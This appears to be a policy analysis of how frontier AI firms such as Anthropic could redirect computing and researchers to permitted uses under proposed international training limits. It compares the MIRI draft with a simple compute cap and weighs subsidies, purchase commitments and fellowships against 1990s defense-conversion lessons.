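When defense orders fell, contractors could make and sell any civilian product. An agreement to limit frontier AI would give firms less freedom. They could continue only the AI work that remained legal (the "permitted uses") and would have to stop or change the rest. No such agreement exists, but researchers have proposed some in enough detail to show what work a firm might keep.

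### Two proposals

The most detailed text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement.

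The draft's main limits apply to training, the process of adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well. They depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

- Below 10²² operations, a firm could train what it liked without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to open its training code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
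- Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training altogether. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training runs above 10²³.

These limits are low for a large AI firm. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in under three hours. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the upper limit allows.

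*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a newer text on when such limits should be relaxed, assumes a much simpler restriction than the MIRI draft. China and the members of NATO would agree only to cap the computing used to train a model. The table below compares the MIRI draft with what such a cap implies.

| Activity | MIRI draft | Cap on training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models for customers | Allowed on monitored chips | Allowed |
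| Training a new general model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Banned above the cap |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations | Depends on how the cap counts it |
| Narrow systems, such as medical diagnosis | Encouraged, with possible exemptions from the training limits | Allowed below the cap |
| Safety evaluations | Allowed, with possible exemptions | Allowed |
| Research on better ways to train general models | Restricted | Allowed |
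| Design of more efficient AI chips | Restricted | Allowed |

Scher and colleagues differ most from Finke over research. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. If that continued for five years under a fixed cap, a training run at the cap would match one that needed 243 times as many operations at the start. Finke accepts this improvement, but Scher and colleagues want to prevent it, so they restrict the research as well as the computing.

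This decides whether most of a firm's researchers have to move. Under a cap alone, they could keep looking for better algorithms and data, and the firm would have better models to sell each year. The MIRI draft would make much of that work illegal.

### Companies, chips and staff under the MIRI draft

The draft would leave companies in private hands. Owners would keep their clusters, but any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would check what the chips were being used for, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not verify. Chip factories could keep producing, although the coalition could limit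 their annual output.

Governments would watch researchers more closely than chip owners. Each government would stay in contact with people working on topics close to the restricted ones and penalize those who did restricted research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment, and place auditors inside organizations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues expect that some experts may lose their jobs. They cite a precedent for helping these experts, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work.

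The proposals also differ on how long the limits would last. Scher and colleagues would keep them until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might require a years-long record of solved safety problems. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising the cap. A firm that expected the cap to rise soon would have good reason to keep its research teams together instead of moving them. Finke warns that developers might use the time before an expected expiry to prepare a larger effort.

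### What a frontier firm has

The best figures are for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It was the first frontier AI firm to file for a public share sale, and it published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Other firms may be quite different.

Anthropic already sells products on a large scale. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these customers can leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion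 of future revenue under contract.

Most of Anthropic's computing does not serve these customers. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the share for serving customers at less than a third. Kahn gives the cost of serving them as $2.4 billion, which would be 27 percent of the total. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, but this is more than the entire computing bill, so it probably includes other research expenses such as salaries.

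Anthropic's computing costs are rising quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. This implies that its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third.

Anthropic rents nearly all this capacity, and its own capital spending in the first half was only $482 million. But it has promised to rent far more. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts at least $542 billion of future computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. The totals differ because journalists included different contracts and leases. Tully's figure is the most useful here because it separates the payments the company cannot avoid from the rest.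 Of $630 billion in contracts, $441 billion (70 percent) cannot be cancelled.

Anthropic has large reserves to meet these bills. Mowshowitz reports $131 billion on hand, and in the first half its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. OpenAI had a weaker starting point. It reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

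There is much less information about staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They added up the contributors named in announcements or papers for six models, got 2,708, and rounded up generously to allow for firms that publish no such lists. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these people work on new models and how many on existing products.

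Investors have paid for growth far beyond current sales. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. That is five to seven times its annual revenue rate in the third quarter. By October, Tully expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion at the share sale, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that some investors were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

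### Which assets could serve permitted uses

The table below sorts these assets by how easily a firm like Anthropic could use them under the MIRI draft, from easiest to hardest.

| Asset | Size | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models and their customers | $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter | Sales continue |
| Chips that serve customers | About 27% of first-half computing costs | Same work, under monitoring |
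| Chips for research and training | Most of the rest | Serving customers, if there is enough demand |
| Computing already ordered | $441 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel | Serving customers, but the bill comes due either way |
| Researchers | About 5,000 across the top firms | Narrow systems and safety work for some |
| Plans for more capable models | Much of the company's valuation | None while the limits last |

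Firms can easily move chips from training models to answering customers' questions, because the second task doesn't require such fast connections between chips. In training, thousands of chips each work through part of the data and then combine their results before the next step. To answer a question, a small group of chips holds a copy of the model and does not need to exchange results with other groups. The owner of a training cluster will therefore have paid for faster networking than this work requires. Anthropic already has software that assigns its workloads across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, which should make the shift easier.

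Scher and colleagues would use the same technical difference for enforcement. Inspectors could require slower connections between groups of chips, so that a cluster could run existing models but not efficiently train new ones. Connections within each group would have to stay fast, because a large model may not fit on a single chip.

Finding enough customers would be much harder. If serving customers took 27 percent of Anthropic's computing in the first half, the company could have handled nearly four times as much use by devoting all its computing to them. Other firms would be doing the same, so the price of running a model would probably fall. Lower prices would help customers and could increase use, but might not raise revenue. No published study appears to have estimated the extra demand.

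The contracts are a bigger problem than the chips. At the third-quarter rate, $441 billion is about six and a half years of Anthropic's revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be $44 billion a year, leaving $23 billion of the company's current revenue for staff and everything else. Over five years, they would be $88 billion a year, more than its current revenue. The company could try to rent out spare capacity, but every other AI firm would have spare capacity at the same time.

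Much of the loss could therefore fall on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers if an AI firm could not pay. The three cloud companies have also invested in Anthropic, so they could lose money on both their contracts and their investments. No source seems to have examined whether an international agreement would release AI firms from these contracts, or who would bear the cost if it did.

Researchers are the hardest asset to sort, because their usefulness depends on what they know. Someone who prepares medical data could easily move to a diagnostic system, and someone who tests models for dangerous behavior could keep doing so. A specialist in training methods could apply known techniques to a narrow system, but could not keep looking for better ways to train general ones. The draft doesn't restrict safety research as a whole, and Scher and colleagues want the field to grow, but safety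 researchers would need an exemption to train a large model for an experiment.

### What a restriction would take away

A freeze on new models would not directly end current sales. Unlike a missile plant after its last order, a frontier AI firm already has a product that civilians buy. The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 by the time of its filing, so some growth could probably continue with existing models.

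The firm would lose the prospect of better models, and with it much of the value that investors expect. If Anthropic's annual revenue stayed at $67 billion and investors valued a company that had stopped growing at five times its revenue, Anthropic would be worth about $336 billion, 65 percent less than its $965 billion valuation. The multiple of five is invented, but any plausible one would give a large loss.

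This would matter to employees as well as investors if part of their pay were in shares. Raising money, which Anthropic has relied on heavily, would also become harder. So the company could have a profitable product and still be unable to meet contracts it signed expecting rapid growth.

It is uncertain how long current sales would last. Customers respond quickly to differences in quality, and Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when it fared poorly against its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it claims it would lose to competitors if that plan failed. That risk depends on competitors continuing to advance. Under an agreement that bound everyone, no rival could legally release a larger new model, so the firms with the best models on the day it took effect might keep their lead for years.

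Such an advantage would also encourage firms to train the largest model they could before the deadline. Under the MIRI draft, a firm could keep running any model created before the agreement took effect. A long negotiation could therefore increase frontier training in the short term.

Competition between existing models could still push prices down. Some developers have released models openly, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could prevent people from using them. Kahn notes that Anthropic warns investors it may have to cut prices. A frozen model would also become dated as programming languages and the news changed, although a firm could give it access to current documents without retraining it. There appears to be no study of how these conditions would affect sales.

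### Whether anyone can draw the line

One objection to any such list is that product work and capability research use the same engineers, chips and code. No independent critic appears to have examined the MIRI draft's boundary in detail, but Scher and colleagues concede many of the difficulties. They say their definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude things like spellcheckers. They also find no sharp line between AI chips and other chips.

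Suppose a firm wants its coding assistant, built on a model from before the agreement, to make fewer mistakes on long tasks. The table below shows how the draft would treat different ways of doing this.

| Change | Operations used | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Write better instructions for the model | None | Allowed |
| Train it further with a standard method | 5 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
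| The same | 5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| The same | 2 × 10²³ | Banned without an exemption |
| Invent a better training method and test it | 5 × 10²¹ | Probably restricted research |

The limits on computing are clear, because an inspector can count operations. The limit on research is much less clear, because it depends on whether a method would significantly improve general-purpose models. Engineers might not know that until they had tried the method, and a small enough test would need no approval.

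The first row is less certain than it looks. The draft's definition of methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, which does not change the model. But Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that they want the research ban to cover advances in the algorithms used to run models. A firm that found a cheaper way to run its existing model might therefore have done restricted research, even though running that model is one of the main things the draft allows.

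A more serious difficulty is that running a model can be a way of doing AI research. The draft mostly does not restrict this use because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could substantially advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if models could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people ran them as well as how they trained them, which would be more invasive. According to Mowshowitz, automating AI development in this way was Anthropic's core business plan by October 2026. The permission to serve existing models is therefore the part of the draft most likely to need rewriting.

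Scher and colleagues reply mainly that officials can settle unclear cases as they arise. A research office would classify work as prohibited or merely monitored, and answer companies' questions. They compare it to the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret. They also argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending the funding and publication of restricted work would stop much of it. Intelligence agencies would probably notice large secret efforts, because these would need many people and chips.

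These replies are reasonable when the aim is to deter a large secret project, but they are less helpful to a firm planning a legal business. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days, and the United States and China could then make the change last. A company that had moved 200 researchers into a permitted field might find that field restricted. A cap on training alone would largely avoid this problem because inspectors would only have to measure computing, but it would also allow the steady improvement that the MIRI draft is meant to stop.

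## Designing a program to redirect AI firms

A government that restricted some frontier AI work would have to make many of the choices the Clinton administration made in 1993, but for firms that already have civilian customers. Some lessons from the 1990s are supported by several independent findings, some are supported by only one or two cases, and others are extrapolations from missiles to software.

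Most proposals for slowing, or "pacing", AI date from the second half of 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including the head of Anthropic, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Few of the proposals that followed discuss paying AI firms.

### Setting one aim

The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) lost support partly because its backers wanted different things from it, such as jobs and cheaper weapons. This suggests that a program to redirect AI firms should have a single aim, though the evidence is only one case.

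The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed the closest thing to a conversion plan for AI. Under its proposal, the government would define which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. Firms that crossed that line would get incentives to move computing and staff into serving customers, building applications, doing safety research, or strengthening society's defenses. IFP also wants officials to plan how to keep AI companies commercially viable.

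These aims can conflict. A firm that used all its freed chips to serve customers would spread the benefits of AI but add nothing to safety research. Doing so could also make later limits harder to impose. Barnett (2026) lists society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies among the reasons governments could lose the ability to restrain AI in *The Closing Window*, and expects each to make the other worse.

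If the government only wanted more safety research, it might not need to restrict anything else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that divides its computing among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more capable. In the model, shifting computing from customers to safety research early reduced the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. But taking computing from customers does not delay any capability, so it would not satisfy anyone who wanted more time.

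The rest of this section assumes that the aim is to move computing and researchers out of restricted work and keep them out while the limits last. By this standard, a firm succeeds if it uses its freed chips to serve paying customers, and fails if it secretly continues its restricted research, even if it also opens a large safety lab.

### Measuring the loss

Estimates of the peace dividend varied about fourfold depending on the baseline, which is good evidence that a program needs to choose its baseline first. For an AI firm, the government could measure the loss against the firm's current business or against the growth its investors expected. A company like Anthropic may lose nothing relative to its current business but could lose more than $600 billion relative to expected growth.

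An invented firm shows why. Its annual figures are:

- Customers pay it $15 billion.
- Computing costs $10 billion, under contracts it cannot cancel. Of this, $3 billion serves customers, $6 billion goes to capability research, and $1 billion goes to safety work and safeguards.
- Staff and everything else cost $4 billion. This includes 900 capability researchers at $1 million each.

The firm has a surplus of $1 billion. An agreement then requires it to cut capability research by two-thirds, from 60 to 20 percent of its computing, which frees $4 billion of computing and 600 researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) illustrates its proposal with similar numbers, in which capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

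On the first day the firm keeps all $15 billion of its revenue, because its existing models stay on sale. Its costs don't change either, so it still has a $1 billion surplus, along with $4 billion worth of idle computing. If it used all the idle computing for customers, it could handle 2.33 times as much use as before. Other firms would try the same thing, so suppose competition cuts the price in half.

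The government could offer a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy permitted work. In this example, it would pay the cost of any computing that is still idle. It could instead offer a matching grant that covers half the cost of permitted research using the idle computing and the 600 researchers. The table shows what each option would cost the government at three levels of customer demand.

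| Customers' use at half the price | Revenue | Idle computing | Result without help | Cost of purchase commitment | Cost of matching grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | $11.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.75 billion loss | $2.5 billion | $1.55 billion |
| Twice as much | $15 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion surplus | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2.33 times as much | $17.5 billion | $0 | $3.5 billion surplus | $0 | $0.3 billion |

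The answer depends mostly on how much more customers use the models when the price falls. That increase determines whether the firm needs any help, and the purchase commitment could cost from nothing to $2.5 billion a year depending on its size. The matching rate matters less. If the firm had to pay 70 percent of the research cost, as two of the TRP's programs eventually required, the largest grant would fall from $1.55 billion to $0.93 billion.

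The price the government pays also matters a great deal. Even at half the old price, customers pay $2.50 for work that uses $1 of computing. If the government paid that market price for the $2.5 billion of idle computing, it would spend $6.25 billion.

Some evidence suggests that demand would be strong. In April 2026, Tech Brew (2026) reported that customers wanted more computing than AI companies could supply. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400 percent in a year. But that growth came while models were improving quickly, so it is weak evidence of how much people would use models that had stopped improving.

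### Deciding whom to help

Displaced defense workers did about as badly as other people who lost manufacturing jobs, and in the industries Kelley and Watkins surveyed, fewer than one plant in ten depended heavily on the military. These findings strongly support basing help on the size of the loss, whatever the industry. A large AI firm with many customers might need no help, but a lab that did only capability research and had no product to sell could lose nearly everything, much like General Electric's missile plant in Pittsfield.

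Communities would probably need less help than in the 1990s, because a data center can switch from research to serving customers without moving. The places most at risk are those waiting for a new data center. IFP mentions Jay, Maine, which backed a plan for a data center that would reuse the infrastructure of a closed paper mill and bring back some of the jobs. If AI firms suddenly had spare capacity, they would have less reason to build there.

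### Comparing the instruments

Nobody in the 1990s tested one form of help against another, so any ranking of them for AI is an extrapolation. The cheapest option for the government is a rule with no payment, and most of the 2026 proposals take this form. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the government could require each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 percent for everything else.

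Requiring a firm to use a minimum share of its computing for customers is risky because the firm doesn't control demand. The invented firm would have to use $7 billion of its computing for customers. If their use rose by only half, the firm could fill only $4.5 billion of that and would break the rule. A cap on capability research avoids this problem, because the firm can comply by leaving chips idle. Meta might make the shift voluntarily. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that the company could move computing from research to serving customers.

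Another possible rule is that firms could use only older models, perhaps several months old, to help with AI research. Researchers would keep their jobs and chips but work more slowly, so there would be very little computing to redirect and little loss to compensate. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors a cap on research computing over such a lag but finds the two close.

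Research grants already exist on a small scale. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists the topics on which the foundation invites proposals. A public program could take its topics from the Singapore priorities. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to contract directly with AI companies. One purpose would be to subsidize computing for the companies' alignment teams, which try to make models behave as intended.

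The TRP never established how much of its research would have happened without grants, and this problem could be worse in an AI program. An AI firm with idle computing capacity could offer it as its half of a matching grant, even though it has to pay for that capacity anyway. The government then couldn't tell from the contribution whether the firm thought the research was worthwhile. It could require cash or newly hired staff instead, much as the TRP's managers favored applicants who offered cash.

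Private grants might also shrink just when they were needed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the main funders of AI safety have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, limits that reduced the value of AI companies would reduce the money available for safety research.

Prizes pay only for results. IFP proposes them for technology that can verify what AI chips are doing, and cites the ZPrize cryptography competitions, which awarded over $4 million and produced average speed gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times. But prizes suit small teams with a clear target better than hundreds of people who need a salary.

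IFP suggests that the government commit in advance to buying antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. This would help an AI firm only if a drug company hired it. IFP also proposes Operation Patchlight, which would give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power. These are closer to what an AI firm could spare.

No published proposal appears to offer AI firms compensation for giving up restricted work. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* provides a rough guide to the cost, estimating that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, delaying a gigawatt of capacity by a year would cost over $5 billion. But delaying a new data center is different from idling one full of aging chips, so this is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

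The next table shows the main options applied to the invented firm in the worst of the three cases, where customers' use rises by only half. All 600 researchers would receive fellowships at their old pay.

| Instrument | Annual public cost | Firm's result | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap with no payment | Auditors only | $2.75 billion loss | Less restricted work |
| Staff fellowships | $0.6 billion | $2.15 billion loss | Work by 600 researchers |
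| Matching grant | $1.55 billion | $1.2 billion loss | Research on idle chips |
| Purchase commitment at cost | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion loss | Services or products |
| Full compensation | $2.75 billion | Breaks even | Nothing beyond the cap |

An agreement could also release the firm from its contracts for idle computing. The firm's loss would fall to $0.25 billion, as with the purchase commitment, but cloud companies rather than taxpayers would bear the $2.5 billion.

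### Securing buyers

Government orders made integrated circuits affordable and kept Grumman's mail trucks in production, while streetcars and factory-built houses lost buyers when subsidies shrank. These cases suggest that steady government purchasing works better than a research grant when no private market exists yet.

AI firms already have a private market, so public money should go to useful work that nobody will pay for. IFP's "Great Refactor" is a good candidate. It would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. Everyone uses this code for free, so no single company has much reason to pay for the whole job.

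The government should buy tested, working code rather than hours of chip time. Paying by the hour would reward a firm for using more chips than it needed, as cost-plus contracts rewarded high costs. It would also make sense to set aside money for the whole job at the start, since a firm is unlikely to reorganize around an order that Congress could cancel the next year.

### Removing incentives that pull the other way

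General Electric and Ingalls both returned to defense when military spending rose. These cases suggest that a firm will drop permitted work once restricted work looks more profitable. The strongest reason for an AI firm to do this would probably be the expectation that the limits will end. Finke notes that under most proposals to limit AI development, the agreement would eventually end.

What the program does with research teams should therefore depend on how long the limits last. In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. A government would waste money if it paid a firm to break up a research team for so short a time, but it could give the team temporary permitted work instead. If the limits were meant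 to last for decades, a team that stayed together on full pay with little to do would be a warning sign.

The government could also encourage firms to build more capable models by paying extra for the best ones. Officials who fear falling behind China may want to do this. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much AI computing power as China matters more to the US than a few months' lead in research. If that is right, the military could benefit more from using existing models widely than from buying slightly better ones, and orders for existing models would not undermine the agreement.

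### Placing specialist staff

We have fairly good evidence that general retraining programs suited defense engineers badly, since the engineers made little use of them and had long spells of unemployment. Fellowships might do better, but that is an extrapolation, because nobody tried them on a large scale in the 1990s.

There is clearly interest in such positions. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowship (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). But that program was about public policy, and the number of applicants doesn't show how many frontier researchers would give up their jobs to take part.

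The fields that could use these researchers are also very small. According to IFP, even some optimistic counts put the number of people working on technical ways to verify AI agreements at barely 50 worldwide. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff. The hypothetical firm alone would release 600 researchers, far more than the verification field or CAISI could quickly absorb. A government would have to build up managers, laboratories and equipment before the limits took effect. IFP estimates that an ideal set of chips for testing verification methods might cost tens of millions of dollars.

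Pay would be another difficulty. Giving each of the 600 researchers a $300,000 fellowship would cost $180 million a year but replace less than a third of their old salaries. Some might move to a country outside the agreement, which Barnett warns would make the limits on research harder to enforce. Others might accept lower pay because they support a slowdown, as the July statement suggests. The program should let individuals apply without their employer's approval, since the firm may prefer to keep them waiting.

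### Fixing the measures before spending

Evaluators could not tell what the TRP had changed because nobody followed the applicants who lost. Good evidence supports planning how to measure a program's effects before it starts. For AI, that would start with a reliable record of how each firm uses its computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular, audited reports of this kind as the first step toward pacing.

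Dean and Larsen describe how to produce them:

1. The firm logs every job it runs, with the chip hours used and who started it.
2. It sorts the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

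If firms began reporting a year before any payments, the government would have a baseline that TRP officials lacked. There would still be too few frontier firms for a good statistical comparison, but there are more researchers to compare. If a fellowship had more qualified applicants than places, officials could choose among them by lottery and record where those chosen and those not chosen worked one and three years later. As with the TRP's projects, officials would need about 130 in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a large difference.

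### Objections to paying AI firms

The simplest objection is that a company with billions of dollars in sales needs no subsidy, which is correct in two of the three cases in the worked example. A government could meet this objection with a standby commitment that would pay only if auditors found that a firm had tried and failed to sell its freed computing, and would cost nothing if private customers appeared. There is also a political argument for having a program ready, because contractors and towns without other prospects lobbied to keep building weapons. But an AI firm could also spend public money on lobbying to end the limits.

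Critics also expect firms to relabel restricted work as permitted. Officials did something similar with the 1993 initiative when they added existing programs to it. Leicht thinks limits on computing look fairly easy to game. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would use a broad definition because they think restricting some harmless work is better than missing work that speeds up AI. If auditors still could not tell restricted work from permitted work, the definition could drop its exceptions for narrow safety research and narrow products. That would make it easier to enforce but would also restrict some of the work a redirection program is supposed to encourage.

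Lifland and colleagues would instead have firms publish their safety work, so that auditors don't have to decide whether it is really safety research. A firm that disguised a capability advance as safety research would have to share the advance with its competitors. This is a clever deterrent, but if a firm went ahead anyway, everyone would have the advance.

Audits can limit relabeling but not eliminate it. Dean and Larsen think strong measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if firms tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the hypothetical firm could hide $600 million of capability research a year, on top of the $2 billion it is allowed.

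A harder problem is that permitted work, even when done honestly, may still advance what the agreement restricts. Gan found that committing computing power to safety research before knowing how well the research will work has little downside, unless it also advances capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count any work that advances both safety and capabilities as capability research, and would report separately any customer use that firms feed back into training.

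Those rules cover computing but not money. If customers' use rose 2.33 times, the hypothetical firm's surplus would grow by $2.5 billion a year. It could save this money for a larger training effort after the limits ended, and auditing its chips would not prevent that. A government concerned about this would have to phase the limits out slowly or control the size of later training runs.

Finally, the payments could encourage firms to overbuild. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei thinks it is better to lose some customers for a while than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. A promise to buy idle computing would weaken that caution. Barnett similarly expects that governments might stockpile chips before a ban. The commitment should therefore cover only capacity a firm ordered before the government first announced its plans, and pay less than full cost.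 At 80 percent of cost, the government would pay the invented firm $2 billion for its $2.5 billion of idle computing, and the firm would bear the other $500 million.

### Early signs of failure

An overseer would not have to wait years for a final evaluation. Several problems could show up in the first year or two:

- The program's money is still unspent months after the limits begin, as happened with much of the conversion money in 1993.
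- Officials add existing AI programs to the total so that it looks larger.
- The share of computing labeled as safety research jumps in a few weeks, but the same people are doing much the same work.
- Models improve faster than the permitted amount of research can explain. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities regularly for this reason.
- Most grants go to projects that firms had started before they applied.
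- A firm's sales to the government grow while its freed computing attracts few private customers.
- Research teams stay together on full pay with little to do, although the limits are meant to last for many years.
- Specialists leave for countries outside the agreement, or officials lose track of where they work.
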